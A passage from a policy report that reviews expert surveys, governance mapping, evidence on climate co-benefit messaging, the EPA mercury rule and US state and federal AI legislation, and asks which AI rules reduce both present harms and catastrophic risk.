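| Advanced information security | 66% | 36% |
| Registering large training runs in advance | 46% | 34% |

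These ratings suggest that reporting, audits and evaluations can reduce both risks, and that limiting what a model can do, or who can use it, helps mainly with weapons. The difference is only six of the 76 experts for audits, but 32 for limits on capabilities.

Information security scores poorly on reducing bias because protecting a model from theft doesn't make it fairer. The survey had no separate category for privacy, where good security might have scored much better. A measure's apparent effect on present harms can therefore depend on which harms the researchers ask about.

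Experts gave registering large training runs a rating against CBRN risks that tied for the lowest of all 27 measures. Registration only tells an authority that a developer plans to train a large model, while the thresholds in current laws also trigger duties to assess risks and report incidents. The low rating therefore need not contradict the verdict that training thresholds probably reduce catastrophic risk, but it is a good reason not to expect much from a threshold that triggers no such duties.

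The survey provides little evidence about how existing laws perform, because Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. New York City's audit law has fallen short on both execution and oversight. The survey also concerned measures taken by developers of large general-purpose models, so its high rating for bias audits does not cover audits of hiring tools.

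Respondents could say how strongly they agreed that a measure would work, but not how much harm it would prevent. So a measure that almost all respondents expected to help slightly could outscore one that half expected to help enormously. Liability was not among the 27 measures, so the survey provides no evidence for or against it.

### What experts expect to remain

In a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led team asked 272 experts how dangerous AI would be with and without further action. The team surveyed them in three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

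For each of 24 risks, experts familiar with it divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios for the next five years. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no AI-specific protections to those they already have. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. All 24 stayed above 5%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%, and the estimate for competition between developers fell from 16.6% to about 7%.

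The study cannot show how much of either fall would come from audits, reporting or any other measure. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of pragmatic mitigations short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different sets of policies. If one expert pictured strict audits, another pictured chip controls, and both lowered their estimate from 20% to 12%, their average would fall by eight points without showing which policy accounted for the fall. The researchers also didn't ask which mitigations would work, what they would cost or what side effects they would have.

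"Catastrophe" means something different in this study than in SB 53. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as privacy or democracy. The threshold for deaths is 20,000 times California's but, unlike in California's law, the harm does not have to come from a single incident. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. Harm from fraud or false information could therefore accumulate into a catastrophe, so a measure against those present harms might also reduce catastrophic risk as the study defines it, but not as California does.

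The percentages are also opinions and may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and in long-range forecasting studies, specialists have often rated extreme outcomes as much more likely than skilled general forecasters did. The team did not ask for a combined probability, and 18 risks above 10% do not make at least one catastrophe almost certain, because the outcomes are probably linked.

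The list of five remaining risks is more useful for comparing measures than the exact percentages. Reporting, audits and evaluations can address dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, but they do little about unemployment or the concentration of power. Some forms of compute oversight might even concentrate power further by giving governments or cloud companies control over who can build AI.

### Which risks the rules cover

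The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also mapped which risks governance documents address. It used an AI model to classify more than 1,000 laws, proposals and standards from the AGORA archive as of March 23, 2026. It found that the most covered risks were security weaknesses, governance failures, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were the welfare of AI systems, risks from interactions between AI agents, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

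Good rules on security, reliability and transparency could reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk, so their prominence is encouraging. The gaps are more worrying because two of them, concentration of power and environmental harm, are among the five risks that the Delphi experts still put above 10% after mitigation. A third, interacting agents, became a practical problem four months after the date of the map's data, when about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

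However, the map is a better guide to what lawmakers write about than to what the law requires. Most of the documents are American, and many are federal proposals that never became law. The classifier tends to count a document as covering a risk when it contains only general language about governance. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* said that its result for failures of governance could not be relied on at all. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the researchers chose the classifier during the pilot by comparing five AI models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

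Enacted laws can have different priorities. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from annual defence acts and concern national security.

A rule can also mention a risk without doing much about it. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other instruments against 29 types of risk. An instrument scored 0 if it ignored a risk, 1 if it mentioned it, 2 if it included some protection, and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64, but one person assigned the scores, and averaging across every risk penalises a law that deals thoroughly with only one. The paper also found that enforcement provisions are almost absent, which is more informative because even a narrow law needs them.

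### When two rules require the same test

Counting documents can also overstate protection, because several rules may require the same action. The second rule may then add nothing, just as a carbon tax may not cut sulphur emissions any further under a binding sulphur cap.

Suppose a developer sells a model in both Europe and Illinois, and the model has ten weaknesses that could help someone make a pathogen. The developer would find and fix five of them without any law. A test required under the EU's Code of Practice would raise the number to eight. The developer's Illinois framework promises the same test. The gain from the Illinois law is

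weaknesses fixed under both laws − weaknesses fixed under the EU rule alone.

If the EU enforces its rule, the Illinois law adds 8 − 8 = 0 fixes. If the EU doesn't enforce it and the developer would otherwise skip the test, the Illinois law adds 8 − 5 = 3. With a 20% chance that EU enforcement fails, the Illinois law adds an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 fixes. Duplication therefore has some value as insurance, but much less than the eight fixes the Illinois law might appear to produce.

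Illinois could add more by requiring something the EU does not. If its auditor found that staff had run part of the test badly, and a repeat exposed a ninth weakness, Illinois would deserve credit for that fix even if Europe enforced its rules perfectly. A compulsory test of how the model responds to suicidal users might add still more, because the EU's Code leaves that test optional. If the developer would have fixed two of ten faults voluntarily and the test led it to fix seven, the law would have produced five additional fixes for a present harm.

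The comparison with a pollution cap is imperfect because a cap sets a maximum for total pollution, while a testing rule sets a minimum for each developer. A careful developer may already exceed the minimum under both laws and change nothing, while a careless one may have to change a great deal to comply. Regulators would therefore learn more about a rule's value by checking the least careful developers than by averaging across the industry.

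## Whether promising both gains wins political support

The four proposals most likely to reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk are not yet law. Their supporters hope that a measure with two benefits can win over people who care about only one. Climate campaigners have long hoped for the same, and researchers have tested the idea in dozens of experiments.

### Health and economic arguments for climate policy

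An early survey on climate change was encouraging. In *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015) surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries, most of them students. Participants imagined their country after people had acted on climate change and judged what else would have improved. Those who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to vote for green politicians, save energy at home or donate part of a possible prize. This held even among the 908 participants who doubted that climate change was real. Expecting less pollution and disease was least strongly linked to willingness to act, although researchers have measured cleaner air more than any other co-benefit.

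These results are only correlations. People who already support climate policy may expect it to bring many benefits, in which case advertising those benefits would not win new supporters.

In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) report two experiments in which they randomly assigned 1,664 Americans to read a case for climate policy based on lower climate risk, economic gains, a stronger community or better health. None of the three alternatives to the climate-risk argument reliably raised support for climate policy or willingness to act. Bernauer and McGrath think people have already heard so many claims about the subject that one more has little effect. They advise governments to keep climate risk as the main argument.

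Later research supports the health argument more strongly, at least as a way to change opinions. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 54 studies. Health messages raised support for environmental policy in four of five comparisons with no message or an unrelated one. They were more effective than environmental messages in five of nine comparisons and no less effective in the other four.

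Changes in opinion did not reliably lead to action. Four of the randomised trials measured actions such as clicking a link to sign a petition. Two found no effect, and in the other two the health message made people less likely to act than a standard climate message did. In an experiment with 335 members of the Canadian Parliament, a health message was no better than an environmental one at getting them to post in favour of climate action. Only 8 of the 44 randomised trials met at least three of the review's five quality criteria.

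In a newer trial of more than 30,000 people in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa, health messages were twice as effective as traditional environmental ones at shifting attitudes, according to the Mail & Guardian. The effect could still be small in absolute terms, and the Wellcome Trust, a health charity, funded the trial.

Few of these studies test the effect of promising two gains together. *Public support for policies to improve population and planetary health* tested this for policies to reduce consumption of alcohol, meat and high-calorie food. People supported a policy more when they read evidence of several benefits than evidence of one. But Bain and colleagues cite research in which climate and co-benefit arguments weakened each other among American conservatives. Opponents also make counterarguments in a real campaign. *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health* describes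 a study in which the health argument was less persuasive when Americans also read a message denying climate change.

It is harder to persuade people to pay than to agree. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel et al., 2026) tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans and found that none increased donations to environmental causes. Officials have also been hard to persuade. *Health co-benefits and trade-offs of carbon pricing* cites several studies suggesting that even large estimates of health gains have had little influence on climate policy. One reason is that officials often leave uncertain climate benefits out of their calculations and look for the cheapest policy rather than the one with the largest net gain.

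### The mercury rule and the price of cleaner air

Side benefits can also justify a regulation in a cost-benefit analysis, but a rule that depends on them is open to attack. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from coal- and oil-fired power plants. Mercury builds up in fish and can harm the brains of children whose mothers eat the fish. The agency expected the rule to cost $9.6 billion a year. The only benefit of lower mercury emissions it could value in dollars was a slightly higher IQ for some children in families that catch freshwater fish, worth $4 million to $6 million a year.

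The equipment that captures toxic pollutants also reduces fine particles. With that reduction included, the benefits were between $37 billion and $90 billion a year. Each dollar spent produced at least $3.85 in benefits if the agency counted the particles, and less than a tenth of a cent if it counted only the mercury benefits it could put a dollar value on.

Opponents argued that the EPA was using a mercury law to regulate particles. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate power plants under that law, but left open whether side benefits could count. The EPA reaffirmed its decision in 2016, reversed it in 2020 under President Trump and restored it in 2023 under President Biden. In 2020 the agency argued that other parts of the Clean Air Act already dealt with particles, so gains from reducing them could not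 justify a rule about mercury. The limits stayed in force throughout, and most power companies had already installed the equipment.

In January 2026 the EPA went further and stopped putting a money value, in any rule, on the health gains from reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution. It announced this in its analysis for new limits on gas turbines, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency will no longer produce figures like the estimate of $49 million a year in harm from the data-centre turbines in Southaven.

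The agency's reason was that its past estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions are much lower. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* reports that the agency promised to resume the estimates once its models meet "rigorous" standards, but set no date. A spokesperson said the agency still considers health even when it does not put a price on it. The agency will also keep estimating how much pollution each rule prevents, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

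Critics reply that the agency still counts the costs to industry in dollars, which tilts the comparison towards weaker rules. Resources for the Future, a research organisation, points out that independent scientific panels consistently supported the old method, which included ranges as well as single figures. It adds that cost estimates are uncertain and biased too. The critics' argument is stronger, because omitting the uncertain health figures encourages readers to treat the gain as zero, which is further from the evidence than the old estimates were.

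The practical effect is less clear. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told Axios that the agency had mostly used these figures to win support for its rules, not to decide what the rules should be. Bryan Hubbell, who worked at the agency for 27 years, thinks the change makes it harder to explain to the public what a standard would do for their health.

An AI regulator could face the same attack if it justified a rule by reductions in a harm that lawmakers had not authorised it to address. Suppose a state office responsible for catastrophic risk required frontier developers to test how their chatbots respond to suicidal users, and defended the cost by pointing to the teenagers it would save. A developer could argue that the office had no authority over that harm. Lawmakers could prevent this by naming both harms in the statute, but a later administration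 could still change how it counts the benefits, and AI regulators have much weaker numbers to defend than the EPA did.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Critics of the 2023 statement feared that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. If they are right, a measure that promises to reduce both risks might lose support from the people most concerned about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges one version of the critics' claim, in which warnings of extinction create hype and investment that then distract from present harms. It suggests that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings.

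Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate risks, five about its benefits, or none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

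The extinction stories raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, the stories lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction, but the result just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such fall in the third experiment, which had more participants.

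This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about present harms, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage. Participants also rated the risks separately on these measures, so they did not have to choose between them as a legislature with one free week or an agency with ten inspectors would. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The British government's decision to drop bias from its AI institute's work shows that institutions can narrow their priorities even if the public does not.

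### Which warnings make people want to act

People who care about a risk may not contact a politician about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the messages in each set that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition.

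Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, which had the most consistent scores. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Among the mental health messages, a poorly received one about an AI therapist lowered the average, which shows how much a theme's score can depend on wording when the theme has only three messages.

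The method only ranks messages, so it cannot show that the top one would persuade anyone or that the bottom one would fail. The researchers also did not count real petitions or calls. In their focus groups, people worried about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter, which raises further doubt about the top theme. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, though their result is awkward for campaigners who prefer to talk about extinction.

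Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that popular concerns could lead to protection against catastrophe. Anger over a teenager's suicide could lead lawmakers to require safety tests before release, independent audits, clear liability and whistleblower protection. Regulators could then use those institutions against catastrophic risks too. Trippenbach and colleagues call this plausible but "not automatic", because lawmakers might stop at age limits or parental controls.

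### Separate laws in California

California followed that approach only in part. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, make clear that the chatbot is not human where a user might be misled, and remind children every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. An earlier version also required independent audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

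The two laws have different authors and penalties, and they require reports to different offices. A developer may have to tell California's emergency office about a dangerous model and, from July 2027, send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report on its chatbot. Neither office has to share what it learns with the other. Californians gained some protection from both kinds of risk, but the laws didn't create shared institutions that would help one law strengthen the other.

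There is no sign that Newsom accepted one law to get the other. On the day he signed the chatbot law, he vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots and another that would have limited employers' use of automated decisions about discipline and dismissal. A year earlier he had vetoed Senator Wiener's stricter frontier bill. Broad bills seem to have failed whether they addressed present harms or catastrophic risk, though it is hard to be sure with so few cases.

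A measure can also pass without the most popular argument behind it, as SB 53 did. Extinction was the weakest theme in the message test, yet California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on catastrophic risk. These laws bind a few wealthy developers, some of which supported the Illinois bill, while a law on automated employment decisions affects thousands of employers. Another Illinois bill, which combined public safety with child protection, failed despite promising both gains.

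### The fight over state AI laws

In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argued that the dispute between people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe was helping technology lobbyists. They proposed that both groups campaign for audits, incident tracking, disclosure, clear liability and more expertise in government. A broad coalition formed the next year, but it had a different aim.

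In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and people worried about catastrophic risk. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a compromise. It cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, provided those laws did not burden AI too heavily.

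This offer would have traded one risk for another, because laws protecting children and musicians would have had some chance of surviving, while a law like SB 53 would have had very little. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within days because she thought its protections too weak, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole ban. The coalition held because its members agreed that states should be free to write rules and, much as Stix and Maas had recommended, did not have to agree on what the rules should require. As a result, the victory produced no audits or incident reports.

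President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. The draft was meant to spare state rules on child safety, on most data-centre infrastructure and on how state governments buy and use AI. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and New York and Illinois completed their frontier laws in 2026 anyway.

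The order's exceptions cover some present harms but not others. They protect children but not job applicants, and the order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination for criticism. Discrimination is a well-documented present harm, yet laws against it were as exposed to the order as rules on frontier models. Advocates who accept an exception for child safety could therefore lose protection against both bias and catastrophe. People worried about either risk have a practical reason to oppose such a bargain together, even if they never agree on which matters more.
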